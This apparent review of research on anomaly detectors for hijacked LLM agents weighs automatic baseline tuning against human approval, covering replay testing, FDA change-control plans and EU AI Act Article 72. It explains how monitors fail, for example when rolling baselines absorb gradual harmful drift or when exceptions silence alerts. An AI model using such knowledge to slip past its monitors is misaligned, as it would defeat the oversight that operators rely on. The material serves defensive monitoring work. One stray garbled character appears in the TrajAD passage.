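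*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) cites two earlier works on such errors. TESSERACT (2019) showed that biased splits between training and test data inflate the results of malware classifiers. Arp and colleagues (2022) catalogued common pitfalls in security research, including unrepresentative samples and spurious correlations, patterns that separate attacks from normal activity in one data set but not in general. Agent detectors have the same problem. A random split raised the AUROC of one detector, MCPShield, by up to 25.8 points compared with a split that kept the test tasks out of training.

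The data should also contain both harmless and harmful changes. A rule that quickly accepts anything new will score best if every change is harmless, and a rule that never updates will score best if every change is harmful.

A self-tuning rule should be compared with a static rule that is properly maintained. An engineer can stop most of the false alarms without any automation by raising the invoice rule's limit from 32 to 40 the day after the new tool arrives. A study that compares a self-tuning rule with a limit nobody has touched for a year therefore measures the value of maintenance in general, whether done by hand or automatically.

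Researchers should compare detection rates at equal false positive rates. The static limit of 32 catches 77% of hijacked sessions that average 35 calls. A self-tuning rule that settled at 28 would catch 96% and look much better, but a static limit of 28 would catch just as many and raise the same 228 false alarms a day.

Many studies report only the F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate:

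F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate / (precision + detection rate)

F1 depends heavily on how common attacks are in the test. A detector that catches 90% of attacks and flags 10% of harmless events has an F1 of 0.90 if half of the events are attacks. If only 10 of 10,010 events are attacks, its F1 is about 0.02. When half of the events are attacks, even a rule that flags every event has an F1 of 0.67.

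### Cloud attacks under three kinds of shift

In *CAShift*, Yu, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested eight detectors on cloud systems. They ran web applications in containers, which are isolated packages that share one machine, and recorded the system calls, which are requests that programs make to the operating system. The data set has 27,000 normal traces and 2,500 attack traces (2,000 in another passage), with a total of 4.5 billion log entries. Scripts imitated ordinary visitors to produce the normal traces. The researchers produced the attack traces by replaying 20 scenarios, ten against flaws in the applications and ten against the cloud system itself, such as breaking out of a container into the machine underneath.

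The detectors learned what was normal from one set-up, the blogging software WordPress 6.2 on common container software. The researchers then tested them under three kinds of shift:

- **Application:** two other programs, Joomla and Jinja, in place of WordPress.
- **Version:** WordPress 5.6 and 4.8.
- **Cloud architecture:** two other combinations of container software.

The version test goes from WordPress 6.2, which dates from 2023, to the other two versions, which date from 2020 and 2017. It shows how much a difference between versions matters, but it does not reproduce an operator's upgrade from an older version to a newer one.

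Average F1 across the eight detectors fell from 0.94 without a shift to 0.76 with one. Yu and colleagues report this as a 17% drop, meaning percentage points. By type of shift, the average was 0.82 for other versions, 0.79 for other applications and 0.69 for other container software. The largest single drop was 34 points.

Most of the damage came from false alarms. The best detector was a variational autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reproduce normal records and flags those it reproduces badly. It caught 98% of attacks without a shift and more than 99.9% under each of the six shifts. But with new container software, its precision fell from almost 100% to between 50% and 52%, and its F1 fell to 0.67 and 0.69. A rule that flags everything would score about the same on a test where half the records are attacks, so the detector's alerts no longer helped anyone find the attacks.

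Detection got worse when the researchers switched from WordPress to Joomla and changed the container software at the same time. The variational autoencoder's F1 was 0.59, and a simpler autoencoder's was 0.53.

### When retraining helped and when it hurt

Yu and colleagues then retrained the two autoencoders on samples of the new data. They knew which records were normal because they had produced them, whereas a company would have to pay people to check. They tried four ways of choosing the sample: random selection; DeepGini, which picks the records the model is least certain about; ZOL, which picks those with the largest errors; and KM-ST, which spreads the sample over records with small and large errors.

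The largest gain was 27 points. It took the variational autoencoder from 0.67 to 0.94 on new container software, after retraining on a random half of the new data. Averaging the published scores over all six shifts gives a more mixed picture:

| Share of new data labelled | Simple autoencoder, random | Simple autoencoder, ZOL | Variational, random | Variational, ZOL | Variational, KM-ST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
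| None | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| 30% | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| 50% | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.96 |

The simple autoencoder did best with a small sample and gained almost nothing from a large one. Retraining on all the new data left its average at 0.77. Yu and colleagues suspect it fitted the new data too closely. The variational autoencoder needed at least 30% of the new data to benefit reliably.

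Retraining made the simple autoencoder worse in 33 of 78 tests. On the two other applications, every retraining sample lowered its F1, from 0.90 to between 0.81 and 0.86. This contradicts the researchers' statement that the best model was always a retrained one. Retraining made the variational autoencoder worse in 12 of 78 tests, all of which used only 10% of the new data. In the worst case, on Jinja, retraining on a sample chosen with DeepGini cut its F1 from 0.93 to 0.57, which is lower than the score for flagging everything.

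The choice of sample mattered most when labels were scarce. With 10% of the new data, the variational autoencoder averaged 0.91 with KM-ST and 0.72 with ZOL. Yu and colleagues nevertheless recommend ZOL as the best method overall. Random selection beat ZOL at every budget with the variational autoencoder, and ZOL's advantage with the simple autoencoder came almost entirely from one of the six shifts.

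An operator could not have known any of this beforehand, because finding the right sample size and method takes labelled attacks recorded after the shift, which few teams have. The published scores are also optimistic, because the researchers tried various settings and reported the best result for each scenario. Computing was a smaller obstacle, since preparing 150 million log entries took two hours and training then took one minute on a single graphics card.

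The study has two larger gaps. It reports only F1 after retraining, so a reader cannot tell whether a gain came with a lower detection rate. It also tests only harmless change, with no attacks in the retraining data and no slowly growing harmful behaviour, so the results do not cover baseline contamination.

### OWAD on traffic, logs and logins

Han and colleagues' evaluation of OWAD, the method that picks out the samples behind a shift and retrains a detector on them, comes closer to a fair test because its data is in time order. They used network traffic spanning several years, supercomputer logs and user login records. In the main comparison, each method could use labels for at most 30% of the new data.

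The log results are the most informative, because they include counts of both kinds of error. These are from the first period after the update:

| Method | False alarms | Missed anomalies | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 2,404 | 135 | 0.74 |
| Plain retraining | 2,238 | 233 | 0.74 |
| UNLEARN (learns from past errors) | 3,350 | 105 | 0.68 |
| TRANSCENDENT (learns from unfamiliar samples) | 1,508 | 552 | 0.76 |
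| OWAD | 1,491 | 120 | 0.82 |

F1 can improve even when a detector misses many more anomalies. TRANSCENDENT raised F1 from 0.74 to 0.76 and cut false alarms by 37%, but it also raised the share of anomalies missed from about 4% to 15%. A team that looked only at F1 or the number of alerts would have thought the update was an improvement. However, TRANSCENDENT's designers built it for classifiers that learn from labelled attacks, and Han and colleagues had to adapt it for detectors that learn only from normal data.

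OWAD cut false alarms by 38% and missed slightly fewer anomalies. Two periods later, without another update, it raised 2,519 false alarms and missed 35 anomalies, while the detector that was never updated raised 6,585 and missed 39. The exact size of the benefit is less certain, because another table gives OWAD an F1 of 0.89 instead of 0.82 for what appears to be the same test.

On network traffic, plain retraining achieved much of OWAD's gain over no update. In the first period, OWAD's AUROC was 0.88, which was 0.09 higher than with no update, while plain retraining reached 0.85. Two periods later, the scores were 0.75 for OWAD, 0.72 for plain retraining and about 0.53 with no update. On logins, OWAD scored 0.79 and plain retraining 0.78 in the first period. Two periods later, OWAD scored 0.81 and plain retraining 0.77.

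The timing of the update had a surprisingly large effect. On the logs, OWAD scored about 0.65 in the third period when the researchers had updated the detector in the first, but below 0.45 when they updated it in the second, closer to the test. Han and colleagues think the shift had by then grown too large for one update to correct. If they are right, waiting for strong evidence before updating may make the update less effective.

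The share of new data that needed labels also varied. Han and colleagues judged 5% enough for logins, 10% for network traffic (5,000 connections a year) and 30% for logs, where many entries are identical and people had to read fewer than 1,000. Some rival methods did worse than no update when few labels were available, and some beat OWAD when nearly all the data was labelled. When each method updated in all ten periods, full retraining did slightly better than OWAD on some login tests but used dozens of times as many labels.

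The field test on a Chinese power grid lasted 18 weeks, from October 2021 to February 2022. On one device, false alarms rose from 45 in week 1 to 1,678 in week 18 without an update, but only to 154 with an update in week 9. On a second device, the update cut false alarms in week 18 from 3,103 to 98. On a third, false alarms rose from 14 to 79, but OWAD's test found no shift, so nobody updated the detector.

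These are large reductions on a working system. But analysts reviewed only the alerts, so the misses are unknown. The comparison detector had also gone 18 weeks without maintenance.

### Updating without people

OWAD relies on people to check the samples it selects. Mousavipour, Dimanchev and Ghaderi (2025) tried to remove that step in *Adaptive Anomaly Detection in Evolving Network Environments*. Their system, NetSight, first learns from network traffic correctly labelled as normal or harmful. It then labels new traffic itself, checks for a shift, selects the samples that explain the shift and retrains on them. A penalty limits how much retraining changes which connections the model treats as similar.

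The main test used ten years of traffic recorded at Kyoto University. NetSight learned from 2007 traffic, adapted to 2011 traffic and then classified traffic from 2011 to 2014. Its F1 score was up to 11.72% higher than OWAD's and up to 7.42% higher than that of SSF, which stores representative samples.

The comparison favours NetSight in some respects and OWAD in others. NetSight started with labelled attacks, while OWAD learns only from normal data. The rival methods received correct labels for 5% of the new data, half of what Han and colleagues considered enough for network traffic. However, Mousavipour and colleagues reported OWAD at the threshold that gave its best results, which an operator could not have known.

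By 2014, three years after the update, every method performed close to chance, even the top-ranked one. Retraining on all the old and new data worked better than NetSight's selective update, so the selective method's main advantage is that it uses fewer resources.

A second test, which used 2017 traffic for training and 2019 traffic for adaptation and testing, is much weaker. The 2019 data had only 24,919 usable normal connections, so the researchers generated 1,245,236 more by blending real ones. About 98% of the "normal" traffic was synthetic. They describe this step before the split into adaptation and test data. If they generated the data in that order, blends of the same real connections could be in both sets.

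They also kept internet addresses, connection identifiers and timestamps as inputs. A detector could use these to learn which machines attacked and on which days, instead of what an attack looks like. Arp and colleagues warn about this kind of spurious correlation.

NetSight comes closest of these systems to being fully self-tuning, but it also has the greatest risk of baseline contamination because it learns from its own labels. The tests did not include an attacker who tried to exploit this.

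### Simulated AI agents

Shukla compared AMDM with simpler alternatives. AMDM monitors AI agents by combining moving averages with a joint test of five scores. The simulated agents modernised software, checked data quality and wrote credit memos. Shukla inserted four kinds of anomaly into their event streams: drift from the assigned goal, unsafe or invented answers, sudden negative feedback from users, and jumps in cost.

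| Method | Delay, goal drift | False positive rate, goal drift | False positive rate, all anomalies, 95% detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static thresholds | 12.3 s | 4.5% | 18.6% |
| Moving average only | 9.8 s | 2.8% | 12.2% |
| Joint test only | 10.1 s | 3.1% | 10.4% |
| AMDM | 5.6 s | 0.9% | 7.5% |

The abstract gives only the goal-drift figures, which make AMDM look five times as precise as static thresholds. The last column shows a reduction by a factor of 2.5 across all four anomaly types, with every method's threshold set loosely enough to catch 95% of anomalies. This is the better guide, because the goal-drift figures come from whatever thresholds Shukla had chosen and are reported without a detection rate.

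These false-alarm rates are still high for a busy system. If each of the invoice agent's sessions counted as one event, AMDM's 7.5% rate would mean 750 false alarms a day, compared with 1,860 for static thresholds. With ten hijacked sessions a day, only about 1% of AMDM's alerts would be true.

The comparison is also weaker evidence for adaptation than it seems. The static method checks more than ten metrics separately, so its false alarms add up. Fifteen independent limits, each with a false-alarm rate of 0.3%, would have a combined rate of about 4.4%, close to the 4.5% in the table. Testing the scores jointly, without an adaptive threshold, lowers the false-alarm rate at 95% detection from 18.6% to 10.4%, and adding adaptive thresholds lowers it to 7.5%. Nearly three-quarters of the improvement may therefore come from joint testing.

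The reported detection times are also inconsistent. AMDM detected goal drift 6.7 seconds sooner than static thresholds, and unsafe answers 7.5 seconds sooner (after 4.2 seconds rather than 11.7). Yet Shukla states that AMDM was between 2.3 and 3.9 seconds faster across anomaly types.

Shukla also collected 8,400 events over two weeks from an assistant that office workers were using. Two people marked the anomalies independently and mostly agreed. This could have been the most valuable part of the study, but the paper reports no separate results for it. The abstract attributes its figures to simulations and real-world experiments without separating the two, while the goal-drift table averages ten simulated runs. The three business case studies do not show how well the monitor works in practice, because Shukla reviewed published summaries of them without running the monitor.

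### Agent detectors and change over time

Two better-documented agent detectors had no test of this kind. *TraceAegis* learns the usual order of an agent's tool calls and the conditions under which each call makes sense. Its designers built a clinic agent and a purchasing agent, with 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal traces each. With the best language model for each agent, F1 reached 0.97 for the clinic agent and 0.94 for the purchasing agent. When a technology company's staff attacked their own system in a red-team exercise, *TraceAegis* caught 132 of 140 abnormal sequences.

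All of these traces came from agents whose tools and tasks stayed the same. The best clinic result implies about 10 false alarms in 300 normal traces, or 3.3%. The designers gave no false positive rate for the red-team exercise.

In *TraceAegis*, new traces can add relations between tools but can never remove old ones. This suggests that an agent that gained a tool would gradually stop causing false alarms, but that if one attack entered the training traces, its sequence of calls would stay acceptable permanently. Nobody has measured either effect.

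*TrajAD* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a small language model trained to find errors in agents' work, such as pointless loops or a failure to stop. The researchers introduced errors into correct runs and paired each altered run with its original, giving 63,484 runs, half of them anomalous. None of the errors were attacks. The験 closest test of a shift used a new kind of task. A model trained on mathematics, reasoning, coding and web browsing was tested on tasks in simulated physical environments. Its F1 score, averaged over normal and anomalous runs, was 83.1%, compared with 83.8% for a model that had trained on those tasks. The gap was wider for locating the faulty step, which the first model got right 38% of the time and the second 53%.

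This result suggests that some detectors can work on a new task without any tuning. However, Liu and colleagues tested only one transfer between fixed data sets, and did not update the model after deployment or follow an agent over time.

The gap is common. Of the eleven evaluations of agent detectors that Abbasi and colleagues examined, three tested no change and eight tested a limited form, such as unfamiliar tasks or new types of anomaly. The test of one detector, Praetor, replaced 20% of the tools but used only harmless traffic. Attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the mixed test sets, and no study varied that share.

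Abbasi and colleagues then ran the missing tests on their own detectors. One had an AUROC of 0.879, but if 2% of sessions were attacks, it would raise 12.2 false alerts for every true one. When the share of familiar tools fell below about half, the detectors that had been best became the worst, because an unfamiliar tool produced an input they had never trained on. Randomly hiding some tool names during training largely fixed this, so a better design can remove part of the need for tuning.

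Automatic tuning did not help when the benchmark changed. None of the detectors trained on one collection of agent runs did better than chance on another, although a detector of the same type scored 0.996 when trained and tested on the second collection. A language model that checks each action against the user's request did transfer without training on either collection, with an AUROC of 0.930. But with an open model and the default decision rule, about nine in ten of its alerts would be false at an attack rate of 2%.

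Dubey's recalibration after the switch from Qwen to Llama is the clearest example of a gain on real agent runs, but it needed runs of the new agent that were known to be healthy.

### Failures reported in 2026

Drift rules developed on one language model can fail badly on another. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes rules that researchers developed on GPT-4o mini and applied unchanged to long conversations with Llama 3 70B and Gemma 3 12B. A CUSUM test detected a deliberate change in only 6 of 18 conversations with Llama and 1 of 18 with Gemma. With Llama, a simpler threshold rule raised an alarm in 11 of 18 changed conversations but also in 6 of 12 unchanged ones, so an alarm was very weak evidence of a change. With Gemma, it flagged 16 of 18 changed conversations and 3 of 12 unchanged ones.

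Setting new thresholds would not have solved the whole problem. In an earlier part of the study, with the false alarm rate fixed at 5%, the best method detected only 6.7% of changes. The models' reasoning began to deteriorate at the first turn, so the period meant to define normal behaviour already contained the decline. The ADWIN test never raised an alarm, but only because the researchers had left a term out of its formula.

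*From Admission to Invariants* (Fernandez, 2026) shows a baseline absorbing harmful change in a simulation where an agent gradually moved from mostly safe tools to riskier ones. In one 300-step run, safe tools made up 72% of calls in the first 50 steps and 26% in the last 50. The anomaly score from a rolling baseline peaked at 0.388, then fell to 0.270 as the baseline adapted, although the agent had not gone back to its old behaviour. Fernandez's own monitor, which compares the agent with a record fixed at the start, showed the deviation continuing to grow.

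This supports keeping a fixed reference, but the simulation does not show that static rules fail. Fernandez reports that ordinary rule enforcement raised no violations. In the 300-step example, it could not have raised any for a forbidden tool, because none of the six tools the agent could call was forbidden. A static limit on the share of risky calls would have been a fairer comparison.

### Gains and losses compared

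The figures below come from different kinds of systems and use different measures, so their sizes cannot be compared across rows. One "point" is 0.01 of F1.

| System | Type of tuning | Labels needed | Gain | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud system calls, simple autoencoder (Yu and colleagues) | Retraining on new data | 10–100% of new data | Up to 27 points | Lower F1 in 33 of 78 tests |
| Cloud system calls, variational autoencoder (Yu and colleagues) | Retraining on new data | 10–100% of new data | Up to 27 points | Lower F1 in 12 of 78 tests, all with 10% labelled |
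| Supercomputer logs, OWAD (Han and colleagues) | Retraining on samples that explain the shift | Up to 30% of new data | False alarms down from 2,404 to 1,491 | None in this test; misses fell from 135 to 120 |
| Supercomputer logs, TRANSCENDENT (Han and colleagues) | Retraining on unfamiliar samples | Up to 30% of new data | False alarms down from 2,404 to 1,508 | Misses up from 135 to 552 |
| Power-grid logs, OWAD (Han and colleagues) | Retraining on samples that explain the shift | Review of selected entries | False alarms down 91% and 97% on two devices | Misses not measured |
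| Network traffic, NetSight (Mousavipour and colleagues) | Retraining on the software's own labels | Labelled attacks at the start, none later | F1 up to 11.72% higher than OWAD's | Close to chance by 2014 |
| Simulated agents, AMDM (Shukla) | Moving averages and a joint test | None, but a quiet period for calibration | False positive rate of 7.5% instead of 18.6%, at 95% detection | No separate results on real events |
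| Simulated agent, rolling baseline (Fernandez) | Continuous baseline updates | None | Not measured | Anomaly score fell from 0.388 to 0.270 during harmful drift |

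## Which tuning can be automatic, and which needs approval?

Few operators have enough labelled attacks to tell whether a tuning change improves or worsens detection. An organisation can still let software make every change, ask a person to approve each one, or let software act within limits a person has set.

### The case for full automation

Approval takes time. Suppose a release on a Friday evening raises the invoice agent's mean from 20 calls to 28. If nobody can approve a new limit until Monday morning, the rule produces about 4,000 false alerts over the weekend.

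Reviewers are also scarce. Salesforce's monitor covers more than 12,000 active agents a day. A ten-minute baseline review of each agent every month would take 2,000 hours, or about a dozen people working full time. According to *Tuning, Coverage & Continuous Improvement*, most detection programmes lose more value through badly maintained rules than through missing ones. The guide gives no data for this, but a rule that waits months for attention can clearly exhaust a team's patience.

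The best reply is that an attacker could have caused the same jump on the same Friday. Software that accepts large changes quickly saves the most work in the cases where a mistake would do the most harm. Reviewers also don't have to check 12,000 agents individually, because one decision can cover every agent that received the same release. If a weekend brings too many alerts, a team can rank them without changing the rule.

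### The case for approval

A missed attack produces no alert, so nothing prompts anyone to reverse a bad change. The broad exception in the earlier example cut the detection rate from 90% to 60%, while precision rose slightly. A person who knows the business might notice that the exempt account handles the largest payments, but software that only counts verdicts would not.

Agreed limits on automatic tuning also matter for accountability. After a theft, a company has to explain why its monitor raised no alert, and "the software had raised the threshold" is a poor explanation if nobody had agreed how high the software could set it.

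But approval alone protects very little. People wrote the exceptions in SigmaHQ's public rules by hand, yet they added more than five for every one they removed. An approver who sees only how many alerts a change will remove has no reason to refuse it, and one who approves fifty changes a day is only nominally accountable for them.

It makes more sense to give people fewer decisions and better evidence. They can set limits in advance within which small changes happen automatically, and review each change that could hide serious harm. Both kinds of change need a test that can show whether detection has got worse.

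### Sorting changes by consequence

| Change | What could happen if it is wrong | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|
| Moving the invoice limit within 31–33 calls | Detection rate of 69% instead of 77% for hijacked sessions that average 35 calls | Software |
| Adding an exception | No alert for the exempt sessions, however extreme | A reviewer |
| Starting a new baseline after a release | Harm that arrived with the release counts as normal | A reviewer who has checked the release |
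| Changing a rule that forbids an act | The forbidden act goes unreported | The rule's owner and a second person |

An engineer should choose the range for automatic threshold changes by its effect on detection, since a change of one or two calls can greatly affect how many hijacked sessions a rule catches. With a limit of 31 calls, the invoice rule raises about 30 false alerts a day and catches 84% of those sessions. At 33, it raises about 6 and catches 69%, and at 34 it catches 60%. The range also has to stay fixed around the last approved value. If it were re-centred on each new limit, ten one-call increases would take the limit from 32 to 42 without anyone's approval.

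Exceptions need approval because their effect is not gradual. A reviewer can make an exception safer by giving it an expiry date and logging the alerts it suppresses. With both safeguards, it may be reasonable to let software add an exception during a flood of alerts, as long as it lapses after 24 hours unless a person renews it.

After a release, the reviewer should check whether the release explains the sessions that the old and new limits classify differently. Reviewers can't approve every daily update of a rolling baseline, so they should instead review its total distance from a fixed reference baseline.

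Software should never automatically tune a rule that forbids an act. If the payroll rule raises an alert every day, either the agent is breaking the rule or the company no longer wants it, and telemetry can't show which. The list of payroll tables is also part of the rule, because an engineer can switch off the rule for a table by renaming the table, without editing the rule's text. Software could safely add new payroll tables to the list, but removing one should require the same approval as editing the rule.

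### Proposing a change and replaying past incidents

A useful proposal states the exact change, the reason for it, its expected effect on false alerts and detection, and the result that would make the team reverse it. If the team doesn't predict the effect beforehand, it can later interpret almost any outcome as success.

The next step is to replay stored telemetry from past incidents through the current rule and the proposed one. Testers don't need to run the agent again, because a detection rule only reads records. They do need to store each incident with the baseline from when it happened. Suppose a hijacked session made 35 calls when the agent averaged 20. If the agent now averages 28 and the limit is 40, a simple replay counts that session as a miss. But the same attack today would add 15 calls to the average of 28, and the rule would flag the total of 43. Storing the incident as "15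 calls above normal" avoids this error.

Suppose the company with 100,000 sessions a day replays 40 past incidents, all of which the current rule caught. A proposed threshold would remove 60% of false alerts but miss 2 of the 40 incidents. The current rule raises about 1,000 false alerts and 9 true ones a day, so the change would remove about 600 false alerts a day and save about 50 hours of daily review, at five minutes per alert. If 2 in 40 is typical, the company would also lose about three true alerts a week.

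Whether that is acceptable depends on how many alerts people read. A team that reads every alert would find fewer harmful sessions after the change, but a team that can read only 100 randomly chosen alerts a day would find 2.1 harmful sessions a day, up from 0.9.

Forty incidents are a small sample, so the true loss could be higher than 5%, with an upper 95% confidence bound of about 15%. At that rate, the overloaded team would still do better, at 1.9 harmful sessions a day, but the team that reads everything could lose nine a week.

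Someone should also read the two missed incidents. If they were the only thefts of bank details among the 40 incidents, the new threshold missed every such theft in the test, and the average miss rate of 5% is misleading.

### What a perfect replay proves

Suppose the company revises the threshold and it now catches all 40. If the new rule's true miss rate is m, and the incidents are independent, the chance of catching all of them is

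(1 − m)⁴⁰

A rule that misses 7.2% of attacks still has a 5% chance of catching 40 out of 40, so a perfect score only rules out miss rates above about 7% at 95% confidence. To rule out a miss rate above 1% at the same confidence, the company would need 299 incidents without a miss.

Assuming that the 40 incidents are independent can overstate the evidence. If 30 of them came from one attacker who repeated the same method, the company has closer to 11 separate cases, and a perfect score on 11 cases is compatible with a miss rate of up to 24%.

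Repeated attempts weaken the result further. If an engineer tries twenty thresholds and keeps the one that catches all 40 incidents, those incidents have been used for tuning and are no longer an independent test. Holding back some incidents until the final check avoids this. The update test in Nautilus Compass, the prompt monitor that learns from verdicts, does not separate tuning data from test data in this way.

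Past incidents also include only harm that somebody found. Testers can fill some of the gaps with planted cases, which are staged harmful sessions. If they stage 100 hijackings that average 35 calls and replay them through the invoice rule, raising the limit from 32 calls to 33 should make the rule miss about eight more. Testing both limits on the same sessions takes fewer cases than testing each on its own set. Planted cases still cover only the attacks that testers think of. The tuning software should not have access to them, or it may fit its changes to the test.

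### Running the new rule silently

A rule that passes the replay can run on live telemetry alongside the current one, recording what it would have flagged without sending alerts.

Microsoft Sentinel includes this step for its anomaly rules, which learn baselines from general security logs. Customers can't edit the built-in rules, so Microsoft tells them in its instructions to duplicate a rule, change the copy and run it in "Flighting" mode while the original stays in "Production". A person then compares the results and decides whether to switch to the copy. Sentinel also shows each rule's threshold, mode and template version.

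The step is worth having even for rules that specialists have tuned. Microsoft describes anomalies as "notoriously noisy", and on March 8, 2026, it discontinued two of its own detections, both for computer-generated domain names, "due to low quality of results". Sentinel's anomaly rules write to a table instead of raising alerts directly, so a bad rule does less harm than it would in a system that acts on every anomaly.

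Silent running gives a good estimate of false alerts within days, though the invoice agent would need a run that includes a month-end. It reveals much less about missed attacks. If real incidents happen once a month on average, a two-week run has about a 37% chance of including one. Planting test cases in the live telemetry during the run helps, and also shows whether records still reach the rule.

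### Partial release, records and rollback

The new rule can then take over for a small share of traffic, perhaps 5%. Unlike a silent run, this shows how analysts handle its alerts and whether any automatic responses work. It also limits the damage. At the 5% loss from the replay, the company would miss one extra harmful session about every 44 days during the partial release, compared with about every two days after a full release.

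For the same reason, a week without a known miss at this stage is very little evidence of safety. The old rule should keep running silently on the 5% so that reviewers can sample the alerts it would have raised.

A version record needs the rule's text, threshold and exceptions, along with the baseline's mean, spread and training dates. It should also include the agent's version, the test results and the name of whoever approved the change, or of the approved range if software made the change. Saving only the text is not enough, because restoring a rule with a threshold of "three standard deviations above the mean" does not restore last week's mean.

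Rollback works best when the team has chosen the trigger beforehand, such as a missed planted case or a much larger drop in alerts than the replay predicted. Software can then restore the earlier version immediately and tell a person afterwards. But the restored version has to suit the current agent. Bringing back the limit of 32 while the agent averages 28 calls would flood reviewers with false alerts again. If engineers roll back the agent, they should also restore its old baseline.

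Restoring the old rule does not recover what the new one missed. If the company's new threshold was in force for ten days, rerunning the old one on the stored telemetry would produce about 6,000 additional alerts, perhaps four or five of them true positives. Reading them all would take 500 hours, so reviewers would have to start with the sessions that resemble whatever triggered the rollback.

### What AWS and Microsoft advise for AI agents

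AWS favours baselines that update themselves, using the rolling updates described earlier. It recommends automated investigation for performance problems, human review for unusual behaviour and immediate escalation for anything relevant to security. People therefore review the anomalies, but the guidance does not include a step for anyone to approve a baseline update or test its effect on detection.

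The choice between automatic and approved tuning matters more when alerts trigger action. AWS's *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment* recommends that software respond to severe anomalies automatically by saving the agent's memory and active sessions, blocking all its permissions, and then notifying other workflows so that they can switch to a fallback. Restoring the agent requires authorisation from more than one person.

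The asymmetry makes sense because stopping an agent is usually easier to undo than a theft. But a self-updating baseline now helps decide when the agent stops. A baseline that is too tight could stop an agent that is working normally, and one that has come to include harmful behaviour might never trigger containment. AWS recommends testing the containment procedure every quarter, and those tests could include planted anomalies to check that detection still works.

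AWS says that adaptive baselines produce fewer false positives than static thresholds, but it gives no figures to support this and no test data for its update schedules.

Microsoft's *Create custom analytics rules for agent anomaly detection* relies more on people. It recommends that each organisation write its own database queries to supplement the built-in rules, then adjust the thresholds by testing them on real data. The queries might flag an agent that works outside its normal hours, suddenly uses many more tokens or reads a data source for the first time. Microsoft claims that without custom rules "an entire class of AI threats goes undetected", but reports no detection rates with or without them.

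Both companies sell the tools they describe. Their advice is a reasonable starting point for engineers, but it is not evidence that either approach catches more harmful behaviour.

### Approving the limits in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more developed model for bounded change, although it applies to medical devices. A manufacturer generally needs a new submission before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. This requirement is awkward for AI software that improves with new data. A December 2022 law therefore lets the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without further submissions.

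The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the current guidance, recommends three parts. A team could write a similar plan for the invoice rule:

| Part of the plan | Content for a medical device | Possible content for the invoice rule |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Each planned change and the performance it should reach | The limit may move between 31 and 33 calls, at most once a day |
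| Modification protocol | Methods for developing, testing and releasing each change | Replay 40 incidents and 100 planted sessions; reject a change that loses any incident or more than 12 planted sessions |
| Impact assessment | Benefits and risks of each change and of all changes together | At 33 calls, 6 false alerts a day instead of 13, but a detection rate of 69% instead of 77% |

In the FDA webinar *Final Guidance* (2025), which covered the previous version of the guidance, officials explained that a manufacturer must follow the plan's methods and meet its performance targets, as well as stay within the described range. Otherwise, the manufacturer has to work out whether the change needs a new submission. For the invoice rule, a move to 33 calls that failed the replay would go to a reviewer even though 33 is within the range.

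Changes to the plan itself generally need the FDA's review. This safeguard is important to copy, because software that could widen its own range would have no real limit. A plan also applies only to the version of the device that the FDA approved with it, so a manufacturer that makes another significant change has to establish the plan again. A range of 31–33 calls should likewise expire when a release raises the agent's mean to 28.

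*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (2026) describes an update made under such a plan. The device, Fibresolve, helps diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a lung disease. The updated version had to meet the original targets for both sensitivity, which is equivalent to a detection rate, and specificity, the share of healthy cases it correctly clears. Setting both targets prevents a developer from reducing false alarms by letting the system miss more cases. The developers also kept patients in the training data out of the test data, and checked that the new version was not meaningfully worse than the old one for subgroups of patients.

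The FDA's predetermined change control plans are better evidence for planned updates than for a threshold that moves every day. The previous version of the guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), explicitly covers changes that software makes automatically. But in practice, according to *AEGIS* (2026), a proposal for governing medical AI, manufacturers generally lock devices after authorisation and validate even planned changes under controlled conditions. *FDA Perspective* (Guerrieri, 2025), a set of slides on generative AI for mental health, still listed the boundaries for automatic updates as an open question.

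Security monitoring is also harder in some respects. Doctors can often confirm a diagnosis later, but a missed hijacking may never come to light. Attackers can also change their behaviour to avoid detection, which a lung disease cannot do. The FDA reviews a manufacturer's plan from outside, whereas a security team that approves its own limits has no such check unless it asks another team to review them.

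### Article 72 of the EU AI Act

*Article 72* of the EU's AI Act, as published by the European Commission, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to set up and document a system for monitoring them after sale, in proportion to the technology and its risks. The provider must actively collect and analyse performance data throughout the AI system's lifetime to judge whether it still complies with the Act. Where relevant, the monitoring must cover interactions with other AI systems. The monitoring plan is part of the AI system's technical documentation, and the Commission has until September 2, 2027 to publish guidance with a template.

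The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* lists employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services among high-risk uses. An agent that only processes suppliers' invoices would probably not be high-risk.

Article 72 has applied since August 2, 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July and postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in the regulated products of Annex I. Article 72 is in a different chapter, so it kept the Act's general date. The legal tracker Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* also gives August 2, 2026 as the date for AI in products such as medical devices.

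The article probably has little practical effect for now, because it requires providers to monitor compliance with requirements that do not yet apply. The amended Act also generally exempts high-risk systems that were on the market before the postponed dates, unless their design changes significantly later. Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030.

Article 72 does not mention changes to the monitor itself. A provider could raise a threshold or start a new baseline without breaking any specific rule in the article, although a monitor that no longer produced useful data would fail its general purpose. The European Commission's *Recital 155*, which explains that purpose, mentions AI systems that continue to learn after sale, but it is referring to the systems being monitored, not the monitor.

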